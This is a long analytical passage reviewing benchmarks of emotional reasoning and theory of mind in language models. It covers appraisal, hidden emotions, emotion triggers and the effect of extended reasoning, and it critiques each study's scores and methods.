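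EmoBench mainly provides evidence about GPT-4 and its contemporaries, because more recent scores reveal little about the current leading models. *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning* (Sreedar, Pillay and Patade, 2026) reports results for small models such as Mistral 7B, which scored 10.5% on understanding before training on similar questions and 20.5% afterwards.

Its answer key also shows how test writers can produce agreement. Four annotators divided points among the options for the questions about responses, and they agreed closely. When two options seemed equally good, the researchers rewrote one so that it would not work in that situation. This makes the questions fair to mark but removes the cases where sensible people would disagree.

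### Asking the person who had the feeling

Before CAREBench, most collections of appraisals recorded outsiders' guesses. In *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models*, for example, Zhan, Ong and Li (2023) collected annotators' ratings and explanations on 24 dimensions for 241 Reddit posts, rather than those of the people who wrote the posts.

For CAREBench, 1,000 people in Britain and the United States described a recent event that had affected them emotionally. A chatbot interviewed each of them and assembled their answers into an account of about 95 words, which they could correct. They then did three things:

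1. They answered one open question about each of the five dimensions, such as "Did you feel like you were in control? Why?"
2. They rated 22 statements, such as "I am responsible for this situation", from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".
3. They chose all the emotions they had felt, from ten groups of positive ones and ten of negative ones, and rated how positive and how negative they had felt overall.

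The result is a chain from situation to reasoning to appraisal to emotion. For 500 of the accounts, five observers each read the text without seeing the writer's answers and went through the same steps as if they were the writer. Six models did the same with their thinking modes off. The researchers compared the observers' and models' answers with the writer's.

The table shows results for the observers and the two leading models. It gives F1 for emotions (higher is better) and average error for ratings (lower is better).

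| | Observers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotions (F1, averaged over accounts) | 0.564 | 0.639 | 0.630 |
| Positive emotions (F1, averaged over accounts) | 0.615 | 0.490 | 0.556 |
| Positive emotions (F1, pooled over all choices) | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.517 |
| Strength of negative feeling (error) | 0.324 | 0.237 | 0.251 |
| Strength of positive feeling (error) | 0.259 | 0.213 | 0.210 |
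| The 22 appraisal statements (error) | 0.389 | 0.357 | 0.365 |

Both models beat the observers on everything except positive emotions, where the result depends on the method of averaging. The observers are clearly ahead if every account counts equally, but Claude is slightly ahead if every choice of emotion does. Under the first method, a wrong choice lowers the score more when the writer felt only one or two positive emotions, so those may be the accounts that models get wrong.

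The observers also fell some way short of a perfect score of 1, although they read carefully and the writers had described the events in their own words. The writers are the best available authority on their own feelings, but people forget, and they may choose a flattering answer. The accounts also reveal some of the answers, because the chatbot asked people how the event had left them feeling. One writer says he felt "upset and frustrated" after his basketball team lost. Observers and models could both use these remarks, so the comparison between them is fair, but the scores partly measure reading rather than inference.

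### Joy, gratitude and relief

In *Chiaroscuro for Emotions*, Bommana, Saim and Jiang (2026) used GPT-5.2 to draft 1,000 scenes, each describing an event that is good for one person and bad for another. They banned about 70 emotional words and phrases, including "smiles" and "frowns", to avoid giving away the answers. The reader must choose one of ten emotions for each person. In one of their illustrations, which is almost the same as the situation of Carla and Ben, an engineer's boss announces her promotion in front of the team, and a colleague who had quietly wanted the same role feels his stomach drop.

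The best model, GPT-5.5, again did worse on positive emotions, matching the human annotators' label for 77% of the negative reactions but only 60% of the positive ones. Before discussing their differences, the two annotators had agreed with each other on 88% of the negative reactions and 84% of the positive ones. In most of its mistakes on positive reactions, GPT-5.5 chose relief when the annotators had chosen another emotion. It labeled about half of the positive reactions as relief, compared with the annotators' 22%, and identified only a fifth of the cases of joy and about a third of the cases of gratitude.

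The model may recognise joy better than this result suggests. On CAREBench, GPT-5.2 identified 84% of the cases in which the writer had felt "glad, happy, joyful", while observers identified 68%. GPT-5.2 is a different model, but the tasks also differ, because CAREBench lets respondents choose as many emotions as they like and Bommana and colleagues allow only one. Someone who wins a prize after an anxious wait is both joyful and relieved, so a model that names the relief may still have recognised the joy. Gratitude is a more consistent weakness for these two models, since GPT-5.2 also missed more of it than CAREBench's observers did, though Claude did not.

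### Control, accountability and certainty

CAREBench reports that models had the most trouble with accountability, control and certainty, and relatively little with relevance. This fits research on children, who understand relevance and congruence earlier than control and accountability. The paper suggests that models may lack the more advanced abilities needed to tell similar emotions apart.

But the observers had trouble in much the same places. Averaging the errors for the statements that belong to each dimension gives the following picture (lower is better):

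| Dimension | Observers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congruence | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Relevance | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Accountability | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Certainty | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Control | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Claude made smaller errors than the observers on every dimension, and GPT-5.2 did so on all but accountability. Control and certainty seem hard for both people and models to judge from someone else's account. Someone writing about a missed promotion will usually make clear that they minded, but may not mention whether they had expected it.

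Large misses add heavily to average error, so the measure favours cautious answers near the middle of the scale. PsyLLM, a small model trained on counselling dialogues, had the lowest error on the 22 statements but was among the worst at naming positive emotions.

In *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, Yeo and Jaidka (2025) tested how well models reason from a situation to an emotion and from an emotion back to the situation. They concluded that models are poor at linking outcomes and appraisals to specific emotions. However, they took the correct answers from theory, and Gandhi and colleagues' results show that theory can differ greatly from people's judgement.

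### Do models reason badly about appraisals?

CAREBench provides little evidence for its conclusion that models fall short at appraisal reasoning, meaning their open-ended answers to questions such as why the event mattered and who was responsible.

Some of the results are automatic scores that measure how much the wording of an answer overlaps with the writer's. The observers scored 0.163 on ROUGE-L and 0.875 on BERTScore, while Claude scored 0.157 and 0.872. These gaps are tiny, and the scores don't seem to track understanding. EmoLLaMa, an older model trained on emotional text, scored higher than the observers and every other model, but was the worst of the six models at naming emotions.

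Two human raters also compared answers for 100 of the accounts. They saw the writer's own answer and judged whether each of the others was consistent with it. They accepted 57% of Claude's answers, 57% of GPT-5.2's and 45% of the observers'. Every model did better than the observers. When the raters had to pick the single best answer, they chose the observer's 15.2% of the time and Claude's 14.9%.

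In one case, a friend's mother had died at 96, and the writer said that it "didn't really help or hurt me". The observer answered that it had hurt, because someone the writer knew had died. Claude answered that it hadn't hurt much, and mentioned the long experience of loss described in the writer's account. The shortcut claim would predict the reverse, with Claude giving the typical response to a death and the observer giving this writer's.

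The models' answers had faults too. When the basketball fan said he had no control because he was only watching the game at home, the observer wrote nearly the same thing. Claude's answer included this too, but added that losing had left him feeling "completely powerless", which is more dramatic than anything he had said. The models' answers were also longer, which gave them more chances to include something that matched.

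The raters often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.25 on consistency and 0.10 on which answer was best. So their ratings don't establish that models reason better than observers, but they also don't support the claim that the best models reason worse.

### When a model's own reasoning makes things worse

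Giving models extra information provides better evidence of a weakness. When the researchers added the writer's reasoning to the account, all six models predicted the writer's appraisals more accurately. When they added the model's own reasoning, most predictions got worse. Claude's score for negative emotions fell by 0.055 and GPT-5.2's by 0.103. Models also usually made larger errors in judging how strong the negative feelings were. The researchers noticed that models tend to exaggerate emotions in their reasoning, as Claude did with the basketball fan, and this may have misled them when they made their predictions.

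These figures also give a fairer comparison with people. The observers always wrote out their reasoning before choosing emotions, whereas the models' main scores come from answering directly. When the models also reason first, Claude scores about 0.58 on negative emotions, still slightly above the observers' 0.564, but GPT-5.2 drops to about 0.53.

Chain of thought helped in the study by Gandhi and colleagues, probably because their stories state the appraisals outright. When a story says that Amy wanted the state college and thought she could influence the decision, the model only has to combine these facts. In CAREBench, the model must first infer what the writer thought, and any wrong inference it writes down becomes part of the evidence for its next answer.

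In a further experiment, the researchers found cases where the writer and an observer had appraised an event in opposite ways, and replaced the writer's reasoning with the observer's. If a model uses appraisals to predict emotions, its predictions should move in the same direction as the human answers. The predictions of Claude, GPT-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B generally did, though less so for positive emotions. Llama 3.1 8B and PsyLLM responded less to the change, although they had named negative emotions about as well as the observers. A model can therefore score well by associating situations directly with emotions. The strongest models seem to rely on this less, though looking for appraisals inside the networks would be a more direct test.

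### Where people disagree

CAREBench also tests whether models can reproduce the variety in people's answers, since five observers of the same event often give five different ones. The researchers asked models for repeated answers and checked whether these varied most on the statements that divided the observers most. The statement with the most varied model answers was also the one that most divided people only 3–5% of the time, about as often as if it had been picked at random from the 22 statements. Telling the model to answer as a person of a certain age, background and personality did not reliably improve the match.

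This part of the study covered only the four smaller models, not Claude or GPT-5.2, and five observers are too few to measure disagreement precisely. Gandhi and colleagues got more encouraging results with larger models and about 20 people per question. The spread of their models' repeated answers resembled the spread of human answers more closely than chance would predict, though less so for appraisals than for outcomes.

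Newer models have a related problem. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), earlier titled *Large language models show fragile cognitive reasoning about human emotions*, compares eight models with 72 people on 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. Every scenario names the emotion, as in "Imagine that you recently … and you felt guilty". The respondent then rates the experience on 17 appraisal dimensions, such as how pleasant it was or how much effort it took. The paper uses these ratings to examine how much experiences of guilt vary and how much they differ from experiences of, say, shame.

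The ratings for one scenario can be treated as a point in a space with 17 dimensions, so each emotion becomes a cloud of points. The researchers measured the average distance between the clouds for different emotions, and the average distance between two random halves of the same cloud:

separation = distance between emotions / distance within an emotion

This ratio was higher for every model than for people. The models' ratings differed more between emotions and varied less within each emotion. A simple statistical classifier that guessed the emotion from the ratings alone reached an F1 of 0.63–0.80 with the models' ratings and 0.26 with people's. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, two of the most capable models in the study, had some of the sharpest divisions between emotions. This looks more like rigidity than the fragility described in that earlier title.

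The study compares individual models with a crowd of people. Each person rated only 30 scenarios, or about two per emotion, so the data cannot show how varied any one person's idea of guilt is. Some of the variation in human ratings must come from people using the scale differently. The researchers report that their findings hold after controlling for noise in the human ratings. They also divided the people into eight groups to match the eight models, and the models still resembled one another more than the groups did.

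Leaving the name of the emotion out of the prompt reduced the pattern but did not remove it. Giving the models different nationalities did not remove it either. Personality descriptions made the answers more varied, but the descriptions that increased variety most also made the answers less like people's answers in general.

To find out when the pattern arises, the researchers examined Olmo 3 7B, whose developers have released versions from several stages of training. The model's examples of each emotion were already too alike after the first stage, which only taught it to predict text. The wide gaps between emotions appeared after a middle stage with many examples of reasoning. Later training to follow instructions and please users changed little, so the uniformity, at least in this model, is not a side effect of teaching it to be a polite assistant.

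## Tests of triggers, motives and concealed feelings

To understand Ben, an observer who knows he is disappointed may also need to know what triggered the feeling, why it mattered to him and why he is smiling. Researchers have studied triggers the longest, because a text often mentions the trigger and a program can look for it.

### Finding the trigger in a text

In 2010, Sophia Lee, Ying Chen and Chu-Ren Huang gave programs the task of finding the words that explain an emotion already marked in a text. *Emotion-Cause Pair Extraction* (Xia and Ding, 2019) removed the marking, so a system had to find both the emotion and its cause. In the paper's example, a policeman visits an old man with his lost money and tells him that the thief was caught, and the old man is very happy. The system should produce two pairs, one linking the clause about his happiness to the clause about the visit and the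 other linking it to the clause about the thief. The best network reached an F1 of 61% on Chinese news stories, about 90% of which contained only one pair.

Conversations are harder because people react to one another and often leave the cause unsaid. Poria, Majumder and colleagues (2020) annotated more than 1,100 dialogues for RECCON, the dataset presented in *Recognizing Emotion Cause in Conversations*. They distinguished the evidence of an emotion from its cause. If one person says "Germany won the match!" and another replies "That's great!", the reply is evidence of happiness and the win is its cause. The better of their two networks picked out the exact words of a cause about 35% of the time. Their experiments excluded the emotional utterances whose cause nobody mentioned, about 5% of the total, although these require the most inference.

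Poria and colleagues also found that a network trained to identify the causes of emotions had instead learned to tell whether two utterances came from the same conversation. Training requires examples of utterances that are not causes, and the researchers took these from unrelated dialogues. The network scored 92% on test questions made the same way, but 23% when the non-causes came from the same dialogue as the causes, because it accepted nearly every utterance as a cause.

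*SemEval-2024 Task 3* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that used scenes from the sitcom *Friends*. Systems had to find each emotional line, name the emotion and locate its cause, and they earned no credit for an answer with an error at any stage. The winning team, whose system included Meta's LLaMA 2, scored 0.32 out of 1 on text alone and 0.38 on a version with sound and video. Some causes were not in the script. In one scene, Phoebe is disgusted because Monica and Chandler are kissing in front of her, which only the video shows.

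### What the trigger leaves out

A system can do well on these tests without explaining anyone's feelings. It would be right to name Carla's announcement as the cause of Ben's disappointment, but it would miss the internal driver, which is his wish for the post. Ben has kept that wish to himself, so a transcript of the meeting contains no sentence expressing it that a system could mark.

Speakers sometimes state the motive behind an emotion rather than the event that triggered it. In RECCON, a frustrated customer says, "I just want my flip phone to work". The annotators marked this goal as the cause of the frustration, but the reader has to infer that the phone is broken.

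Poria and colleagues recognised the limitation. In another of their dialogues, a speaker becomes happy after a friend confirms that he will organise a house party. The two earlier utterances about the party are marked as causes, but the explanation is that the speaker had wanted to take part in a house party and now can. The researchers left such explanations to future work, partly because they found it hard to write instructions for annotating them. When *Is ChatGPT Equipped with Emotional Dialogue Capabilities?* (2023) used RECCON to test ChatGPT, the task was still to identify which utterances had triggered the emotion.

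### A whole episode on video

Li and colleagues built TRACE-Bench to test the trigger and the driver separately, along with what a person feels, shows and brings about in others. It has 3,746 questions about 646 video clips. In one clip, a customer tells a shoe-shop employee that he is going to steal the shoes, and mentions that the shop has a policy of not chasing thieves. The employee stays friendly and offers him a different size. The customer leaves with the shoes. The reference answer divides the episode into parts:

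| Part of the episode | Reference answer |
|---|---|
| External cause | The customer says he will steal the shoes |
| Internal driver | The employee believed this was a routine purchase |
| Feeling | Surprise and anxiety |
| Regulation | Substitution: he shows happiness, to stay professional and avoid a confrontation |
| Effect on the customer | He is surer that nobody will chase him, feels more confident and leaves with the shoes |

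Two people answered 50 questions from each of the benchmark's five tasks, and the researchers scored models on the same questions. The table gives scores out of 100. TRACER is a method that Li and colleagues built mainly on GPT-5.

| Task | People | GPT-5 with thinking | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the feeling and describe how it shows | 83.60 | 57.97 | 60.78 |
| Given the feeling, decide whether and how the person regulates what they show | 72.32 | 41.87 | 49.91 |
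| Given the feeling and how it shows, explain its cause | 85.55 | 75.80 | 84.39 |
| Given the feeling and how it shows, predict its effect | 78.90 | 57.61 | 60.21 |
| Reconstruct the whole episode | 75.40 | 60.48 | 62.59 |
| Average | 79.15 | 58.75 | 63.58 |

A gap of 20 points is large, but two participants cannot show how well people do in general. Li and colleagues report that the participants had the same inputs as the models, but those inputs differed between models. GPT-5 received subtitles and eight silent frames from each clip, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL received up to 60 frames, and only one model received sound. Anyone who saw more than GPT-5 had an advantage. The number of frames probably wasn't decisive, though, because GPT-5 improved only slightly on four tasks and did slightly worse on the regulation task when given sixteen frames instead of eight.

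Some of the gap also has little to do with inferring mental states. In the first task, half the marks are for describing the person's face, body, words and voice. On the full benchmark, GPT-5 scored lower on these descriptions (54.0) than on the feeling itself (59.2), and it had to describe voices it could not hear. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, marked the free-text answers. A person who re-marked 100 of them gave marks that were 0.65 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 4, so the absolute scores are probably too low.

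GPT-5 trailed people by 26 points when identifying and describing a single feeling, but by only 15 when reconstructing the whole episode, so the results do not show that models fall further behind as the episode gets longer. However, reconstruction is not a strict test of depth, because its score is an average over the parts, and a model can get the cause wrong and still earn marks for the effect.

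The strongest models in the comparison, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both date from 2025. Newer models have replaced them and may have narrowed the gap these scores show.

### Motives are harder than events

On the questions about causes, every model scored lower on internal drivers than on external causes. With thinking, GPT-5 scored 72.0 on internal drivers and 78.3 on external causes. Without thinking, it scored 62.6 and 72.9, so writing out its reasoning helped more when it had to infer a motive.

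The older tests could not measure this difference, which is in the expected direction. It may not be a weakness specific to models, since a viewer can see or hear an event but has to infer a motive. The two averages also cover slightly different questions, because the annotators recorded a driver only when the clip supported one.

A motive is also harder to mark than an external cause. In the shoe shop, the reference answer is that the employee believed he was dealing with a routine purchase, which explains his surprise but not really his anxiety. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues write that the theft threatens his job, and that he is concerned about the merchandise and about avoiding confrontation. These are also reasonable explanations of why the announcement mattered to him, but a model that gave one of them might lose marks for disagreeing with the reference answer. The external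 cause leaves much less room for disagreement, because the customer says aloud that he will steal the shoes.

### Seeing concealment where there is none

Models did worst on the regulation task. Their clearest error was reporting that people were managing their expressions when, according to the annotators, those people were showing what they felt. GPT-5, Qwen3-VL and TRACER made this mistake in 76% to 96% of the clips without regulation. Their most common wrong answer was suppression, which means showing an emotion more weakly than it is felt.

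The test may encourage this error. The question supplies the feeling and provides spaces for a tactic, a goal, a target emotion and evidence, which suggests that there is something to find. Missing sound could also contribute, because someone who shouts with a fairly still face can look restrained in eight silent frames. Reporting bias could be a third cause, if writers describe false smiles more often than honest ones.

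When the prompt doesn't mention concealment, models can make the opposite mistake and take a displayed emotion for the real one. Li and colleagues chose 58 moments when the annotators judged that a person felt one emotion and showed another, and asked models for a general description of the clip from an emotional perspective. GPT-5 included the real feeling in 50% of its descriptions and presented the displayed emotion as real in 19%. In the rest, it named some other emotion or left the person's feeling out. Qwen3-VL did somewhat worse, at 38% and 28%.

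Some of these judgements are debatable. In one clip, a guest at a social gathering laughs about a reality television show and calls it garbage, just before her host admits to liking it. The annotators decided that her laughter concealed disgust. GPT-5 wrote that she "recoils with mock disgust", and the researchers counted this as taking the laughter at face value. A viewer could reasonably think she was joking.

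Even allowing for such cases, whether GPT-5 sees concealment seems to depend heavily on whether the question raises it. Wagner and colleagues described this problem as choosing a depth of mentalizing. A model that nearly always answers "suppression" when asked about regulation will find most cases of real suppression, but a user can learn almost nothing from its answer about whether Ben's smile is sincere.

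### Inventing what happened next

When GPT-5 reconstructed whole episodes, it also described events that were not in the video. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check individual statements in the answers against the subtitles and as many frames as it needed. Claude classed 11.0% of GPT-5's factual statements as fabricated. The rate was 3.1% for statements about the cause of the emotion and 17.3% for statements about what someone did as a result. Human reviewers rechecked some of the answers and agreed with Claude in 90.5% of comparisons on whether part of an answer contained a fabrication.

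The researchers attribute these errors to the model treating an early interpretation as fact and building on it. If a model labels the shoe-shop employee as furious, for example, it may then describe him chasing the thief. But GPT-5 also had less information than the model checking it. If none of its eight frames showed what happened next, it had to leave a requested field empty or guess, and it often guessed.

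Another test supports this simpler explanation for much of the problem. GPT-5's fabrication rate fell from 11.0% to 6.3% when it worked from a detailed written record of each clip instead of the eight frames, and to 4.7% with the full TRACER method.

### Making the model cite its evidence

TRACER is designed to stop a model from reading feelings directly off faces and from treating its own guesses as facts. It has three stages:

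1. Qwen3-VL receives one frame per second, plus subtitles, and describes about 8 to 12 moments. Its instructions forbid it to name emotions or causes.
2. GPT-5 takes the position of each relevant character and writes what a moment means for that person, including what is at stake, who is responsible, whether they can do anything about it and what the social setting expects of them.
3. GPT-5 works out the parts of the answer in a fixed order. For each part, it must cite the observations, appraisals or earlier conclusions that support it.

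In the shoe shop example, the method starts by recording the customer's words and the employee's friendly manner. The next steps are to work out what the announcement means for someone who works there, then infer the cause of the employee's feeling, and then the feeling itself. The last step is to compare that feeling with his friendly manner and conclude that he is substituting one emotion for another.

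Requiring GPT-5 to follow a series of steps raised its score more than advising it to think about appraisals. On a sample of 150 questions per task, GPT-5 with thinking averaged 58.87, and 60.61 when the prompt also told it to reason about appraisals before answering. With little thinking, but with the records, the appraisals and the order of steps as guidance, it averaged 58.86. When it had to carry out those steps one at a time and cite its premises, it averaged 64.18.

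On causes, TRACER scored within about a point of people, a negligible difference given 50 questions and two participants. It was 13 to 23 points behind them on the other four tasks. On the full benchmark, it improved on GPT-5 more when the cause was an external event (by 8.8 points, to 87.1) than when it was an internal motive (by 4.4 points, to 76.4).

The gain on regulation is less impressive than it looks. TRACER was much better at citing visible evidence of regulation, scoring 50.3 to GPT-5's 23.6, but only about three points better at naming the tactic. It found more of the real cases of suppression and amplification than GPT-5 did, but also raised more false alarms. Asking a model to justify each conclusion evidently doesn't stop it from wrongly inferring concealment.

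### Hidden feelings in written dialogue

Models that read text don't have to interpret faces, but people can conceal feelings in words too. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on FACET, a benchmark of 480 items in both Chinese and English. Sixty items end with a remark that hides an emotion behind politeness or sarcasm. Another 60 are first-person accounts in which the emotion is apparent. The model must choose the emotion from a list of 62.

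All nine models did worse on hidden emotions than on apparent ones, in both languages. The table gives the percentages for four of them.

| Model | Chinese, apparent | Chinese, hidden | English, apparent | English, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.94 | 57.60 | 60.28 | 31.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.32 | 57.23 | 59.72 | 38.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.95 | 48.16 | 57.22 | 33.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.48 | 51.12 | 46.94 | 25.83 |

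Lv and colleagues call hidden emotion a universal bottleneck. They explain the errors with an example in which a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as "immature", makes no specific criticism and dwells on his own seniority. The junior colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" In the answer key, the hidden emotion is aversion or dissatisfaction. Most models chose grievance, which the researchers describe as mistaking restrained resistance for passive hurt.

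That key is defensible, since the question is pointed and the junior colleague is pushing back. But grievance is also a good answer, because it is unfair for a senior colleague to dismiss someone's work without giving a reason, and in English a grievance is a complaint about unfair treatment, not a passive hurt. The list of emotions was chosen partly for its relevance to Chinese, so the English label may have lost some of the meaning that made it wrong. The researchers used back-translation to check that the scenarios kept their meaning, but small differences between labels matter a great deal because scoring requires an exact match and the list includes aversion, dissatisfaction, grievance, resentment, annoyance, irritability and frustration as separate choices.

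Another item raises the same doubt. Mary discovers that her husband is deleting his chats with an ex-girlfriend. When he denies it, she replies that since he and his ex are chatting so happily, perhaps she should keep out of the way. The answer key includes dissatisfaction and anger but not jealousy, which is also on the list of options and would be an obvious choice.

Nobody has reported how ordinary people score on these items. Psychologists wrote and reviewed the answers, so experts could agree on a key, but a reader choosing from 62 labels might not choose the same answers. People might also do worse on hidden emotions than on apparent ones, so the drop alone is not evidence that models differ from people. The format also matters. GPT-5.1, a slightly later model, scored 96% on *CogToM*'s four-option questions about hidden emotions. Those questions use different stories, but such a high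 score is hard to reconcile with a general inability to recognise concealed feelings.

GPT-5 scored about 7 points lower in English than in Chinese on apparent emotions, and about 26 points lower on hidden ones. Lv and colleagues suggest that Chinese relies more on implicit meaning and English on explicit statement. That would explain why language affects the recognition of hidden emotions, but it does not obviously predict lower scores in English. Scenarios and labels that work less well in translation would produce the same pattern.

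### Recognising a feeling and responding to it

FACET also tests how models reply to someone in distress. A judge compared pairs of replies for qualities such as empathy and naturalness, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. These ratings often diverged from the models' scores for recognising emotions and judging social situations. GPT-5 had the second-highest average on those questions in both Chinese and English, but ranked last of nine models in Chinese conversation and eighth in English. Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored about seven points lower than GPT-5 on the English questions but ranked first in English conversation.

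In one scenario, a woman has prepared an anniversary dinner. Her husband comes home late without a gift, although he recently reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. ByteDance's Doubao told her the evening was so painful because he could remember the colleague's occasion but forget hers. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of options, a reply that would suit almost anyone with a thoughtless husband.

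GPT-5 may nevertheless have understood why she was hurt. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was instructed to penalise long replies and formal, structured advice, so the ratings reflect manner as much as understanding. In English, GPT-5 ranked last for naturalness but second for helping people manage their emotions. Gemini was also one of the nine models tested, though its ratings do not seem to have favoured it much, since it finished third in Chinese and seventh in English. Its agreement with human experts was lowest on naturalness, where GPT-5 did badly.

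## Experiments that add reasoning, structure or training

A score on a fixed test shows that a model went wrong, but rarely why. Changing one thing and testing again can reveal more. If someone can read a sign with glasses on, their trouble was seeing it. Reading the sign aloud to them would also help, but it would not reveal whether they have poor eyesight or never learned to read. Similarly, a method that hands part of a task to a program can remove an error without explaining it.

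Three explanations of models' errors about other minds predict that different kinds of help will work:

- Missing ability: the model cannot make the inference even with the relevant facts in front of it. Extra thinking should do little, and only training or an outside program should help.
- Poor tracking: the model loses track of who saw or heard what. An explicit record should help.
- Poor choice of when to reason: the model can make the inference but often answers without making it, or makes it where nothing calls for it. More thinking should help, but it may also overshoot.

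### More thinking and lower scores

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with four ordinary ones on Hi-ToM, ToMBench and ToMATO, a benchmark of conversations between models playing characters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the ordinary model first in each pair.

| Pair | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
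|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o3 | 60.7 / 74.7 | 82.2 / 81.7 | 79.7 / 81.8 |
| GPT-4o / o4-mini | 60.7 / 54.7 | 82.2 / 79.2 | 79.7 / 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 / 54.9 | 78.2 / 74.9 | 76.3 / 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off / on | 55.8 / 48.1 | 70.5 / 64.8 | 67.4 / 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off / on | 58.6 / 68.0 | 73.2 / 71.4 | 75.4 / 77.5 |

The reasoning models did better on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO, and their results on Hi-ToM were mixed. Only the two Qwen rows compare the same network with and without reasoning, so the score differences in the other rows could come from any difference between the models.

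The researchers also varied o3's reasoning effort, a setting that OpenAI provides. On Hi-ToM, the model's accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort to 69.3% at the highest. On the other two benchmarks, effort made almost no difference.

DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM were mostly very long, with a peak at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Length may not have caused the errors, since a hard question can make an answer both long and wrong. Interrupting the model tests this more directly. When Gong and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of thinking and made it answer, it scored 70.6%, compared with 48.1% with unrestricted thinking. They also stopped models that were about to write "wait" for the third time, since the word usually introduces another round of checking. This raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs from 57.1% to 70.1%. They conclude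 that long deliberation hurts performance on complex questions about other minds.

### The output limit and the answer keys

A simpler explanation is the limit of 2,048 output tokens that Gong and colleagues set for every model that allowed it. English text averages about four characters per token, so the limit falls at roughly 8,000 characters, which is where R1's errors begin to cluster. A model that is still reasoning when it reaches the limit produces no answer and gets no credit.

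Such cut-offs could produce much of the pattern. Questions with more layers take longer to work through, so a model would reach the limit more often on them. This fits R1's scores, which were 98.8% on factual questions but 19.6% at fourth order. Stopping a model's reasoning at 1,500 tokens leaves it room to answer. If the limit also applied to o3, it would have reached the limit more often at higher effort. Counting unfinished answers, or repeating the test with a higher limit, would show whether cut-offs explain the pattern.

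Removing Hi-ToM's 15 answer options raised R1's score from 54.9% to 69.1%, and Qwen3-8B's score with thinking from 48.1% to 62.9%. It slightly lowered Qwen3-8B's score without thinking. The researchers found that reasoning models shown the options tried to justify one of them instead of reasoning from the story. But going through 15 options also uses tokens, so the token limit may explain part of the gain. Having models think before seeing the options helped on Hi-ToM but not on the other benchmarks, where the options partly define the question. For example, when asked why a girl called Xiao Hong smiles at Xiao Fang, one model concluded before seeing the options that she might be suggesting a trip to the park, which was not one of them.

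Hi-ToM's contradictory answer keys are a smaller problem. Gong and colleagues' counts of correct answers imply 240 questions at each order, twice as many as Hi-ToM has, so they apparently used both copies of every question. A model that answered both copies identically could score at most about 88.5%, and o3 came close to that at low effort. But the keys were the same at every level of effort, so they cannot explain why o3 got worse with more effort.

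Using both copies blurred the comparison between reasoning and ordinary models. DeepSeek-V3's 69.4% is the average of 66.5% with direct prompting and 72.3% with chain of thought. The "non-reasoning" models therefore seem to have written out their reasoning for half the questions. Those the researchers report on did better on that half, though the answer keys for the two halves differ somewhat.

By contrast, You and colleagues found that extended thinking raised fourth-order accuracy on HopToM well above that of ordinary chain of thought. The case that long reasoning itself damages inferences about nested beliefs is therefore weak. The gap on ToMATO is harder to dismiss, but it is only a few points for most pairs.

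### Thinking about altered stories

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* tests how thinking affects models' answers to questions about short stories. The researchers wrote new versions of Ullman's altered tasks so that models could not have seen them in training. They gave 14 questions to four reasoning models and also tested one of them, Claude, with its thinking turned off. A correct, well-explained answer earned two points. An answer that was close, or that the model corrected when asked to explain it, earned one.

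Claude earned 71% of the points with thinking and 50% without. In one story, Jake puts children's toys in a shoe box, closes it, writes a label and then reads "nike shoes" on it. Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked "Why?", it changed its answer, pointing out that Jake had packed the toys and written the label himself.

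This suggests that Claude could make the inference but had not made it the first time. But the follow-up question may have been a hint. Claude's reply began by agreeing that the researchers were right to question its answer, and a model that treats "Why?" as criticism might also abandon a correct answer.

No model fully solved four of the questions. In one pair, Adu puts a flower on top of a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. Adu then comes back into the room. Asked where he will look for the flower, all the models chose the chest. The expected answer was the suitcase, since he can see the flower there. The researchers suggest that reaching this answer requires picturing the room. But according to the story, Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and asking where he will look implies that he has not yet seen the flower. Many people might also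 say "the chest", but the researchers did not test any human participants.

They conclude that training models to reason makes them more reliable at finding solutions they could already find, without giving them new abilities. This is compatible with what Gong and colleagues observed, unless both papers are read as being about reasoning in general. Some reasoning can help a model overcome a misleading label in a five-sentence story, while much more reasoning adds nothing, or reaches a limit, in a long story about five people.

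### Finding false beliefs everywhere

Thinking can also change which mistakes a model makes. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness* reproduces results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for a reworded version of ToMi. This version includes true-belief stories, in which the character knows where the object is, as well as false-belief stories.

| Model | False-belief questions (%) | True-belief questions (%) |
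|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 |

When o3-mini reasoned for longer, it became almost perfect on false beliefs but much worse on true ones, so its average stayed at about 64%. The extra reasoning apparently made it more likely to answer as if a character had missed something, whether or not they had. A test with only false-belief stories would have shown a large improvement.

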